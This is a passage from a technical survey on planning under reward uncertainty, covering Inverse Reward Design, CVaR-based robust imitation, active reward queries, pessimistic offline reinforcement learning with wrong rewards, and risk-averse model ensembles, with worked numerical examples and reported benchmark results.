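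Every method did worse with classifier features. A classifier that has only three terrain classes must assign lava to one of them, and on most maps there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell a target, which directly misleads the literal robot. The cautious robot looks for linear rewards on the raw numbers that would reproduce the training behaviour, but that behaviour came from a reward on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. This makes the robot worse both at finding a good fit and at estimating how uncertain the fit is.

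The score counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would score perfectly. Also, everything unfamiliar on the test maps was bad.

### Per step or per path

The worst case can apply to a whole path or to each step separately:

$$\max_\xi\,\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi\,\sum_t\,\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(s_t).$$

The left side uses a single worst-case candidate $w_i$ for the entire path, while the right side chooses the worst candidate separately at each state $s_t$, which is more conservative. In a preliminary comparison, the per-step version avoided lava far more robustly.

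"Inverse Reward Design" attributes this to the robot having only a limited sample of candidate rewards. Suppose the unfamiliar terrains are lava and thin ice, and the sample holds two candidates. One puts lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other reverses the signs. A path across one cell of each totals 0 under both candidates, so the per-path minimum is 0. The per-step minimum is −10 for each cell, or −20 in total. If both terrains are dangerous, only the per-step robot stays away, although neither of its candidates had both dangers right. The per-path robot would have needed a single candidate that penalized both terrains.

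### Compared with what?

Moving the zero of the reward scale doesn't change the choice of a robot that maximises average reward, but it can change the choice of a worst-case robot, because the zero can move by a different amount for each candidate. In the table, the lava path has the lower worst case, −14, so the robot takes the detour. If we instead score each path relative to the lava path, the lava path gets 0 under every candidate and the detour gets +8, −2 and −12. The detour's worst case is now −12, so the same rule sends the robot through the lava. The reference option always looks free of risk, and the robot leaves it only for an option that is better under every candidate.

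Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. The simplest fixes the value of the starting state at zero, so a robot that can't tell which paths are good tends to stay put. Another subtracts the reward of the average training behaviour, $w\cdot\tilde\phi$, under each candidate reward. That behaviour never touched lava, so the lava path's value remains uncertain after the subtraction, and the robot tends to do what it did in training. A third subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all path rewards, which compares a path with the other available paths under the same candidate and so counts a missed opportunity as a loss. In the example, the robot would again choose the lava, because crossing it is about 8 points worse than the detour if lava is harmful, but the detour is about 12 points worse if lava is valuable.

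Training behaviour worked best in Lavaland. The paper attributes this to the training and test maps being similar, so the robot could usually find a path much like the ones it knew. It also suggests that the right choice will vary with the situation.

### What caution costs

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids a giant pot of gold, to use the paper's example. With the numbers above, the detour saves 8 points if lava is harmful, wastes 2 if it is harmless and forgoes 12 if it is gold. The detour is better on average only if crossing an unfamiliar cell would lose more than 2 points on average. Lavaland is built to meet this condition, but in a real deployment the designers would need some reason to believe it holds.

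The method also requires that the true reward, or something close to it, be among the candidates. The paper's example is a robot that sees terrain as colour values, where probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue matches what Alice wants. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) later ran into this problem in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, when they gave the simulated designer a true reward with interactions between features but let the agent consider only linear rewards. The agent became confident and performed badly on new maps. Caution offers little protection here because the candidates are all wrong but agree with one another.

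Later work defines the set of candidates differently, but the requirement still applies. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes planning for the worst reward in a given set as a special case of a broader problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) limits the set by the reward's correlation with the proxy.

Finally, the formula assumes that Alice errs at random when choosing her proxy. Real designers may all forget the same thing, or habitually reward what is easy to measure. If they do so on the training maps, the robot will treat the resulting behaviour as evidence of what they want.

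### Mixing the average and the tail

The right amount of caution depends on the job. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. Their method, BROIL, replaces the worst case with the mix of average and CVaR over reward functions that Javed and colleagues later adopted. In the lava example, with $\alpha$ at 5%, the mix favours the detour when the average has less than 80% of the weight. For small environments, a linear programme finds the best policy exactly.

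One test concerns a factory whose machines age through four stages. Replacing parts is expensive, and doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of very high cost, which grows with age. A risk-neutral policy never replaces anything. The policy that maximises CVaR over the worst 1% of 2,000 sampled reward functions sometimes replaces parts in the second and third stages and always does in the fourth. Policies that balance expected return against CVaR have slightly lower expected return but do much better in the tail.

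The reference-point problem also appears in the other test of BROIL. A demonstrator walks over white cells to an exit, and the agent must then find a route from a part of the map the demonstration didn't cover. A shortcut crosses a red cell whose reward is unknown. The fully cautious version of BROIL takes the shortcut, and only the version that measures returns relative to the demonstrator's goes around the red cell.

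A made-up pair of candidates shows why. Suppose the short cut crosses one red cell and one white cell, and the detour crosses four white cells, as the demonstrator did.

- If white costs 4 and red 5, the short cut scores −9 and the detour −16.
- If white costs 1 and red 10, the short cut scores −11 and the detour −4.

The short cut's worst case is −11 and the detour's is −16, so the cautious agent crosses the red cell. It avoids the detour because white cells might have a low reward. Relative to the demonstrator, the short cut scores +7 in one case and −7 in the other, while the detour scores 0 in both, so the agent takes the detour. Uncertainty about white cells affects the demonstrator's return too, so subtracting that return removes it. Without the subtraction, the penalty can be larger for the harmless route than for the doubtful one.

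The linear programme works only in a known environment with few states. Javed and colleagues replaced it with a policy gradient, which can handle continuous movement. Their method uses the same trial runs for every candidate reward, so it needs more computation but no more runs. They compared this method with Bayesian REX, which infers the same distribution over rewards and then maximises the average reward across it.

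In a simulated reaching task, a robot arm learned from five comparisons between demonstrations, and no demonstration entered one region of the table. The inferred weight on that region ranged from −1 to +1, much like the weight on lava, and its average happened to be positive. In tests where the region could lie between the arm and its goal, Bayesian REX spent an average of 13.5 of 200 steps inside it. The cautious method spent 1.7 steps there and still spent slightly more steps at the target, 102 against 94.5. Results varied widely between episodes, and there were only three training runs.

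In a litter-collecting task, caution improved the main score too. The people giving feedback preferred runs that picked up more litter and stayed out of a grey border zone. Those runs also spent more time in the white interior, so the average reward was about as high for being there as for collecting litter. The robot picked up 1.6 pieces per episode with Bayesian REX and 8.4 with the cautious method. Many candidate rewards put a negative weight on white, so the cautious method treated loitering there as risky. A rival method, which applied CVaR to differences between episodes under a single learned reward, collected 1.1 pieces. This fits the view that aversion to chance doesn't help when the reward is wrong, though the rival method also learned only from demonstrations, not from the comparisons.

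These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because in the litter task Javed and colleagues report the best of several mixes, with 80% of the weight on the average. Training also became unstable when nearly all the weight was on CVaR. In a navigation task, the purely cautious policy did worse than a mixed one on both average return and CVaR. For language models, an ensemble of reward models can replace the sampled reward functions. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the ensemble's average and worst case as limits of one formula.

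### Asking the designer

An agent that can ask its designer about lava does not have to avoid it forever. In the method of Mindermann and colleagues, the agent repeatedly asks the designer to choose between a few reward functions. In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She penalises stopovers but forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the best flight in training left during the day. The agent asks her to choose between two rewards that ignore stopovers, one of which would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but her answer reveals what she would pay to avoid flying at night. In simulations with 20 features, small questions like this led to better choices in new environments than the original method after as few as five answers.

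The questions are still about the training environment, and Mindermann and colleagues note that such questions can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent there, as lava was. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, instead asks about the environments that the agent meets in use, collected in batches, and has the agent plan cautiously until the answers arrive. When new features kept appearing from batch to batch, the agent needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all features were present from the start. The answers came from a program with access to the true reward, which is an easier way to answer than judging reward functions by eye.

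While the agent was still unsure, the cautious planner earned much less reward than the risk-neutral one and often stayed near its starting point. It caught up only when the answers had removed nearly all doubt. A mild penalty on variance did better than a heavy one or planning for the worst case. Liampas also points out that too heavy a penalty might lead an agent to choose a harmful action because it is certain of that action's reward.

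### Better inference or more caution

All these methods depend on a good distribution over rewards, which until recently researchers could compute only for small problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer one from demonstrations on larger problems, up to Atari games played from raw pixels. They also test a small version of the lava problem, with one tile of unknown reward on the short route to the goal. When the agent plans for the average reward, it values the short route at 8.0 and the long one at 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the short route's value to 2.7, and the agent takes the long one instead.

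Their tests on 100 random gridworlds measure how much such caution helps. A score of 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward. The cautious policies maximise CVaR over the worst 10% of reward functions.

| Inference method | True score, planning for the average | True score, planning for CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (slow, near-exact) | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| The new method | 70.8 | 66.9 |
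| AVRIL (older, overconfident) | −22.2 | 36.7 |

With near-exact inference, caution made no clear difference to the true score. This is expected, because the gridworlds came from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so planning for the average reward gives the best average score. Caution improved the bad cases only slightly. It helped much more with AVRIL, whose 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, but the score was still about half of what near-exact inference achieved without caution.

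Bajgar and colleagues also scored the policy that is optimal under the true reward, using the beliefs of an agent that had seen only the demonstrations. Its average over the candidate rewards was 64, but its CVaR was −4 because it freely crosses cells that the demonstrations never covered. The CVaR objective therefore scores this harmless policy 68 points lower than the average does.

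## Learning from recorded data with wrong rewards

The robot in Lavaland avoided the lava because it was uncertain about the lava's reward. An agent that treats a wrong reward as correct can also avoid harm if it is uncertain where its actions will lead. This can happen in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded data. A hospital could use such a method to learn a treatment policy from old patient records without experimenting on anyone.

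In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline agents on rewards that were zero for everything, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Many of the agents still behaved well, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward. The algorithms and the way people collect data both contribute to this result.

### Pessimism about what the data leave out

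An agent that can run trials corrects its own mistakes, because when it overrates an action, it tries the action and sees the result. Online methods therefore tend to raise their estimates for unfamiliar actions so that the agent explores them. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this optimism is harmful offline, because the agent confidently picks actions that the data barely cover and never gets the correction. Offline algorithms instead subtract a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty grows as the data become thinner.

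Suppose the records hold 400 trials of one action, with an average reward of 6, and four trials of another, with an average of 8. If we subtract a penalty of 10 divided by the square root of the number of trials, the actions score 5.5 and 3, so the agent chooses the first. It may miss a better action, but it can learn from less complete data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that an algorithm using raw estimates needs good data on every policy it might choose, whereas a pessimistic one can perform about as well as any single policy that the data cover well.

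Other pessimistic algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or rule out rare actions. Some assume the least favourable values that fit the data, and others learn a model of the environment and plan cautiously within it.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) analyses a pessimistic method whose penalty depends only on the recorded states and actions, so changing every reward in the dataset would not change the penalty. This differs greatly from CVaR over returns, whose penalty comes from the spread of the proxy return and is therefore affected by the proxy's errors.

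Over a whole episode, pessimism applies to an action's consequences as well as to the action itself. An action may be common in the data and still lead to a state the data do not cover. The algorithm gives that state a low value, which lowers the value of the action that leads there. The agent therefore favours actions whose consequences the data also cover, through to the end of the episode. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct, although "survival" here means only that the agent stays within the data support.

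### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect in a five-by-five gridworld. The agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is +1 for the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other step. Once the agent reaches the key, it can stay there for the rest of the episode without penalty.

The data consist of 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava. The recording stops when the agent touches lava, but runs for the full episode length when the agent reaches the key.

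Li and colleagues compared behaviour cloning, which imitates the most common action in each state, with pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). The behaviour cloning agent went into the lava and earned a return of −1.19. PEVI earned 0.92, the best possible return, whether it was given the true reward, zeros, random numbers or the negated reward.

The last case is the most surprising, since the negated reward pays a point for lava and takes one away for the key. PEVI works backwards from the final step. For action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, it computes

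$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \text{average of }\big[r + V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}},$$

where the average runs over the recorded cases, $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the value of the state that came next, $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of cases and $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism. If there are no cases, the estimate is a floor that Li and colleagues set below any return the agent could really get. For the negated reward the floor is $-2-\beta(21-h)$.

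Take $\beta$ = 1, suppose that the lava episodes stop after four steps, and ignore any steps that the two routes share.

- **Key route.** Eight ordinary steps add 0.08, the key subtracts 1 and the remaining eleven steps add nothing. The penalty is 0.1 for each of 20 steps, since each has 100 cases. The total is −2.92.
- **Lava route.** Three ordinary steps add 0.03 and the lava adds 1. The penalty is 0.05 for each of four steps. At step five there are no data, so the agent receives the floor of −18. The total is −17.17.

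The agent therefore heads for the key, even though the reward favors the opposite. It avoids the lava because the recordings end once the lava is reached, not because the lava is unfamiliar, as it was to the Lavaland robot. The lava appears in the data 400 times, always with a reward of +1.

This depends on two choices by the experimenters, the low floor and where the recordings end. With a floor of zero and zero rewards, every route would score zero and the agent would have no reason to prefer the key. If the recordings had also stopped at the key, with no sign that the agent could stay there, the key route would also have received the floor value. The agent would then have preferred any recording in which someone wandered until time ran out.

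### The constrained problem

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi, c)\le 0.$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the reward in the data, which may be wrong, and the cost $c$ is 1 for any state-action pair outside the data support and 0 for any pair inside it. Since the cost is never negative, the constraint means the policy must never leave the support.

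The proof uses the set of all reward functions that match the data. These functions agree with $\tilde R$ inside the support and can take any value down to some $-R_{\max}$ outside it. A pessimistic algorithm finds a policy that, under every one of these functions, does nearly as well as any policy the data covers well. Li and colleagues show that several published algorithms do this. One of the functions is $\tilde R$ minus a large penalty for leaving the support, and a policy can do well under that function only if it stays inside. More pessimism allows a larger $R_{\max}$, and so a larger penalty.

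So far the true reward plays no part. It enters through what the paper calls positive data bias. In the simplest case, every policy that stays within the data is good by the true reward, so it hardly matters which one the wrong reward selects. More generally, a dataset is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased, for a given class of wrong rewards, if every solution of the constrained problem earns a true return within $\epsilon$ of the best. (The full definition also covers approximate solutions, with a correspondingly larger shortfall.) The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

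$$J(\pi^*,R) - J(\hat\pi,R) \le \epsilon + O(\iota),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward $R$. A discounted measure of the chance that $\hat\pi$ leaves the data support is also at most $\iota$, which shrinks as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The data cover everything that the best policy does, so at least one policy can stay inside the support indefinitely.
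- The rewards in the data lie between −1 and 1.
- Permission to leave the data very rarely would raise the proxy return only slightly. Otherwise a brief excursion might be worth the fine.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough, the dataset is large, and training actually finds the policy that the theory describes.
- The data are positively biased.

The last assumption matters most, and nobody can check it without some knowledge of the true reward. The paper describes three ways in which it can hold. The proxy may rank policies correctly within the data, however wrong it is elsewhere. The best policy may have collected all the data, so that a new policy can stay within the data only by imitating it. Or the data may have a length bias, with longer recordings showing better behaviour. Length bias is common where a supervisor steps in before things go badly wrong, or where a failed attempt ends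 early.

Li and colleagues describe offline learning as doubly robust because it can work with either a correct reward or positively biased data. If the proxy leaves out a harm, the penalty for leaving the data still applies to the harmful behaviour when that behaviour is absent from the data or leads to situations the data doesn't cover.

### Sixteen thousand agents

To see how often real datasets have this bias, the researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, while IQL and CQL are popular in practice. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts which action would go with a requested return and has no setting for pessimism.

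The clearest results come from the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. Its true reward gives one point for each step it stays up, adds its forward speed and subtracts a little for effort. The negated reward therefore punishes both staying up and moving forward. The datasets are from D4RL, a widely used collection, and differ in who controlled the robot: a random policy, a half-trained ("medium") one, an expert, or a mixture. The "replay" data are a record of the medium policy's training. These are the scores for ATAC, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100:

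| Hopper data | Average in data | Imitation | True reward | Zeros | Random numbers | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Medium and expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |

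On the medium data, agents trained on any of the three wrong rewards outperformed the agent trained on the true one. The recorded episodes last 457 steps on average, because an episode ends when the robot falls. The agents trained on wrong rewards stayed up for at least 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for the agent trained on the true reward. A hopper that stays up longer also tends to get further, so the strong length bias in the data led agents to perform well even with a wrong reward.

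On the random data, an agent could stay up without doing the task. The agent with the negated reward stayed up for 959 steps on average but scored only 30.5, so it must have spent most of the time going nowhere.

Results for the other algorithms were less consistent. On the medium data, CQL scored 85.0 with the true reward, 55.0 with zero rewards, 36.9 with random rewards and 89.0 with the negated reward. The decision transformer scored between 62.4 and 63.5 whatever the reward, but it does not explicitly maximise returns, so its steady scores are poor evidence that pessimism has an effect.

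The experiment's main comparison favours the wrong rewards because it treats falls differently for them. D4RL ends an episode when the agent falls, which is mathematically equivalent to entering a state that lasts forever and is part of the data. An agent could therefore stay within the data by falling over. To prevent this, Li and colleagues deleted the falls when they trained on wrong rewards, but they kept them for the main true-reward results. When they also deleted the falls in training on the true reward, ATAC's score on the random data rose from 5.6 to 18.8, which removes much of the wrong rewards' apparent advantage.

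They also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each reward by comparing the agents' true scores, which designers who had only the wrong reward could not do. Even with this tuning, results could be unstable. PSPI with random rewards averaged 101.1 on the mixed medium and expert data in the two tuning runs, but 58.8 in the ten final runs.

In 15 robot-arm tasks, the data again made up for some wrong rewards. At inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded in 82% of trials with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, compared with 58% for imitation. At opening a drawer, replacing the reward with zeros cut ATAC's success rate from 72% to 35%, while imitation reached 88%. The researchers had altered these tasks so that success ended the episode with a marker, like the lasting key in the gridworld. In the original tasks, every recording runs for 500 steps, successful or not, and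 the data generally have no positive bias.

### Where wrong rewards did damage

The halfcheetah is a simulated runner whose episodes never end early, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps and there is no length bias to exploit. On the mixture of medium and expert data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward, 46.4 with zeros, 44.9 with random numbers and 41.0 with the negated reward, while imitation scored 67.9. The negated-reward score is close to the medium data's average of 40.7, so that agent in effect copied the mediocre runs. Staying within the data did not prevent this, because the data included mediocre runs as well as good ones.

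When trained on the expert data alone, the same algorithm scored above 92 with every wrong reward, because the learned policy could stay close to the behavior in that data only by running well.

The hopper's replay data show the same problem in a robot that can fall. Agents trained with PSPI scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the negated one, though they stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in both cases. The data contain many ways to stay upright, and only the reward favours the ones that move forward. Algorithms with weaker pessimism did not keep the robot upright when the reward was wrong. IQL's score fell from 61.0 with the true reward to between 1.5 and 16.5 with wrong ones, and CQL's fell from 79.7 to between 1.9 and 7.6.

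CQL did worst on the walker, a two-legged version of the hopper. The last column shows its score with the true reward after the researchers deleted the falls from the data.

| Walker data | True reward | Zeros | Random numbers | Negated reward | True reward, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Medium replay | 74.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Medium and expert | 109.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 | −0.2 |
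| Expert | 108.3 | 108.2 | 108.0 | 108.1 | 108.3 |

On the first three datasets, CQL also collapsed with the correct reward once the falls were removed, so wrong rewards cannot be the only cause. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable without the end-of-episode markers. A larger network did not help.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also trained CQL on the walker's medium data with fully negated rewards, and its score fell from 81.8 to 67.7. This fits the view that the collapse was due more to the deleted falls than to the reward. But their other results are evidence against robustness. On the hopper's medium and expert data, the TD3+BC algorithm's score fell from 105.9 to 16.9 when they negated the rewards.

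Their explanation is that a pessimistic agent still picks the policy that the given reward ranks highest among those the data support. With negated rewards, that policy is close to the worst of them. They also found that much smaller changes to the rewards could do harm if they made bad recorded behaviour look good.

This is another view of the constrained problem that Li and colleagues describe. It is less clear why the hopper performed so much better in their experiments. The deleted falls, the separate tuning for each wrong reward, and the choice of algorithm could all have contributed.

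### Deleting the unsafe steps

If the agent's main strength is staying within the data, designers can try to make the data safe. Li and colleagues did this with 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot receives a reward for doing its job and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every recorded step with a cost, then ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest without giving either algorithm any cost information. The reward here is a proxy that omits a harm, so this experiment tests the effect of omitted harms more directly than the experiments with scrambled rewards do.

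The benchmark counts an agent as safe if its scaled total cost is at most 1. ATAC was safe on nine datasets (on one of them, its cost rounded to 1.00) and PSPI on six. The best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset was safe on seven. The specialised algorithms had access to the costs and the unsafe recordings. Deleting the unsafe recordings worked about as well with less information, which matters where collecting unsafe data would be expensive or unethical, a point made on the project's web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*.

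The four circle tasks went badly:

| Task | ATAC cost | PSPI cost | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle 1 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.69 |
| Point robot, circle 2 | 4.45 | 2.84 | 1.05 |
| Car, circle 1 | 5.51 | 5.92 | 1.73 |
| Car, circle 2 | 5.96 | 5.99 | 2.53 |

Li and colleagues suggest that these datasets are hard to learn safe behaviour from, since the specialised algorithms struggled as well. That explains only part of the result, because one specialised algorithm was safe on the first task and all of them had much lower costs. Generalisation by the neural networks may be another cause. Deleting an unsafe step leaves the steps just before it in the data, and a network that generalises from neighbouring states may give the missing region an ordinary value when it should be very low. The guarantee also requires a safe policy that can stay within the remaining data,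 and deleting steps does not create one.

### Training on wrong rewards as a test

The same experiment can serve as a test of a dataset. Li and colleagues propose training an algorithm on zeros, on random numbers and on the negated reward, then measuring each agent's true return. If $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and $J_{\min}$ is the lowest of the three results, then

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max(J^* - J_{\min},\ 0)}.$$

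The estimate is the best possible return divided by the largest loss in return that a wrong reward can cause. If the best return is 100 and the worst result is 80, the loss is 20 and the estimate is 100/20 = 5. A worst result of 50 gives 2, and a worst result of 0 gives 1. If the worst agent matches the best possible return, the estimate is infinite.

If we take 100 as the best score, the ATAC results above give an infinite bias for the hopper's expert data, about 12 for its medium data and 1.9 for its replay data. The bias for the halfcheetah's mixture of medium and expert data is 1.7.

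In principle, testing the negated reward would be enough. An agent that maximises it perfectly within the data finds the policy with the lowest true return there, so no other proxy could produce a worse policy within the data. In practice, training doesn't maximise the reward perfectly. On the halfcheetah's replay data, ATAC scored 40.3 with the negated reward but 31.1 with random rewards. A good result on three wrong rewards is therefore encouraging evidence about a fourth, but not a guarantee. The estimate also depends on the algorithm as much as on the data, as CQL's results on the walker show.

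The test requires the true reward, both to negate it and to score the agents, but designers who had it in full would not need a proxy. So the test is most useful for benchmarks, where the true reward is known, and perhaps for small trials in which people can judge the results directly.

Benchmark designers have good reason to test algorithms with wrong rewards. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) found that zero or constant rewards were competitive with true ones on many D4RL datasets. It explained this result for expert data, where an algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions will act like an expert whatever the reward. Li and colleagues later added an explanation for data from mediocre policies. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown concluded that many offline benchmarks are unsuitable for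 comparing ways of learning a reward.

Researchers who learn rewards from human comparisons now account for the effect. For *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and colleagues (2024) built new robot-arm datasets, again from mixed replay data, on which performance should depend on the reward. They checked the datasets with the three wrong rewards. In one button-pressing task, an agent trained with the true reward succeeded 88% of the time. With a reward learned from 500 comparisons, the agent succeeded 10% of the time using the standard method and 67% using their own method. An inaccurate reward therefore does reduce performance on these data.

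Two papers from 2026 take similar precautions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also trains an agent with all rewards set to zero on every task, as a baseline that the learned reward has to beat. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* runs most of its tests outside D4RL to avoid the problem.

### More data, and worse data

Offline learning usually benefits from varied data, because the best policy in a wider dataset is at least as good as the best in a narrower one. But variety can hurt when the reward is wrong. Offline methods constrain the agent to behaviour found in the data, so each new kind of behaviour adds an option that the agent might choose because the proxy overrates it.

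In the earlier example, a car can cut across a crowded square, which raises the proxy return from 9 to 10.2 but lowers the true return from 9 to 5.2. If every recording shows steady driving, a pessimistic agent drives steadily, because it has no data on what happens in the square. If the recordings also include drivers who take the short cut and reach their destination, the agent takes it too, even though the proxy is unchanged.

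The hopper results show this pattern. With the true reward, ATAC scored higher on the varied replay data than on the medium data (101.5 versus 84.8), but with the negated reward it scored much lower on the replay data (48.1 versus 91.5). The comparison is imperfect because the replay data also contain more bad runs.

A team that distrusts its reward may do better by training an agent on a narrow set of recordings that the team has vetted. The agent then can't learn from the discarded recordings, and the team depends on its vetting to catch harms that the reward leaves out.

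Data can also be biased toward harmful behavior. Suppose all the recorded drivers cut across the square, and the designers then relabel every trip with the true reward, including the harm. Steady driving would now score 9 and the short cut 5.2, but the data contain no steady driving, so the agent gives it a very low value and keeps cutting across the square even though the reward is correct. In terms of the theorem, the data no longer cover the best policy.

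Li and colleagues raise the same concern about social bias. If the recorded decisions treated some group unfairly, a pessimistic agent will tend to repeat them, and new reward labels will not easily change that. The designers would have to find or collect examples of fairer decisions.

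## Risk aversion across several learned models of the environment

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses risk aversion instead of the usual penalty where data is sparse. Its algorithm, 1R2R, trains a model of the environment on recorded data and then trains the policy inside that model. Without some caution, the policy would exploit the model's errors where the data is sparse.

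Earlier risk-averse offline algorithms dealt with chance and missing data separately. O-RAAC (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) learns the whole distribution of returns and trains the policy to maximise its CVaR. A second network imitates the recorded behaviour, and the policy can only adjust the imitated action. CODAC (*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) also applies a risk measure to a learned distribution of returns, but uses a separate penalty to lower the estimates for actions outside the data.

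The risk measure can work well on its own when missing data are not the problem. Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested O-RAAC without its imitation network on a task in which a car risks a large penalty for driving too fast. A risk-neutral agent reached the goal in 24 steps, 13 of them in the risky range, and averaged 79.8 points with a CVaR of 15.6 at the 10% level. The risk-averse agent took 33 steps, none of them risky, and its average and CVaR were both 48.0.

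### The algorithm

1R2R replaces both mechanisms with a change to the simulated data:

1. Train seven neural networks on the recordings and keep the five that best predict held-out data. Each gives a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Draw ten possible next states from the five models, which all have equal weight.
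4. Rank the ten states by their estimated value and shift probability towards the low ones. With CVaR at 50%, the five worst get a probability of 20% each and the rest get none. At 90%, only the best state drops out.
5. Draw the next state from these altered probabilities and add the step to a synthetic dataset. Each simulated run lasts one or five steps.
6. Train the policy and the value estimates on equal parts recorded and synthetic data, then repeat from step 2.

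When the ten states for an action differ in value, the policy trains on outcomes worse than the models predict. This lowers the action's value, although the algorithm never computes a penalty.

Because the shift happens at every step, mild settings produce strong caution over an episode. Rigter and colleagues tried only 50%, 70% and 90%. They argue that caution at each step suits offline learning because it discourages the policy from leaving the data at any point. It can also make the agent too conservative, and it is hard to interpret over whole episodes, so they evaluated agents by the ordinary CVaR of the episode return. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) reports better results from applying the risk measure to the whole return than to each step.

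### Disagreement and chance

In this made-up example, the ensemble has two models, and each number is the value of the state that an action leads to.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | CVaR at 50% | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Noisy | 4 or 20, equally likely | 4 or 20, equally likely | 12 | 4 | 12 |

An agent that maximises the average prefers the unfamiliar action to the familiar one, because model A's estimate of its reward is too high. Sampling from both models gives the unfamiliar action a reward of 20 half the time and 4 half the time, so its CVaR at 50% is 4, and an agent that maximises CVaR takes the familiar action. It would make the same choice at any level below 80%. CVaR at 50% values the unfamiliar action 8 below the average, which is exactly how much the average overstates its true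 value.

The noisy action produces the same mixture of 4s and 20s, although every model predicts the same distribution for it. 1R2R uses only the pooled samples, which don't distinguish the two actions, so it applies the same penalty of 8 even though the noisy action's average was correct.

Rigter (2022) explains the general reason in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The reweighting can make a bad next state more likely both by giving more weight to the models that predict it and by making that state more likely within each model. Similarly, the adversary in the taxi example could make both a congested city and a bad run of lights more likely.

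For normal distributions, Rigter and colleagues derive the penalty exactly. Let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation of outcomes within each model and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation of the models' mean predictions. If value changes by $K$ for each unit of change in the next state, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{mean value} - k_\alpha\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $k_\alpha$ is about 1.8 at the 10% level, 0.8 at 50% and 0.2 at 90%.

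A drawback of the square root is that noisier outcomes shrink the penalty for disagreement, and so the penalty for missing data. With $K$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 50%, a disagreement of 4 lowers the value by 3.2 if there is no outcome noise. If outcomes already vary with a standard deviation of 10, the same disagreement lowers the value by only 0.6 more than the noise already does.

A one-step problem in the paper shows both effects. An agent that maximised the average picked action 1, which lay outside the data. With CVaR at 10%, the agent picked −0.35, which lay within the data. The action with the best average within the data was 0.4, but the agent did not pick it because its outcomes varied more.

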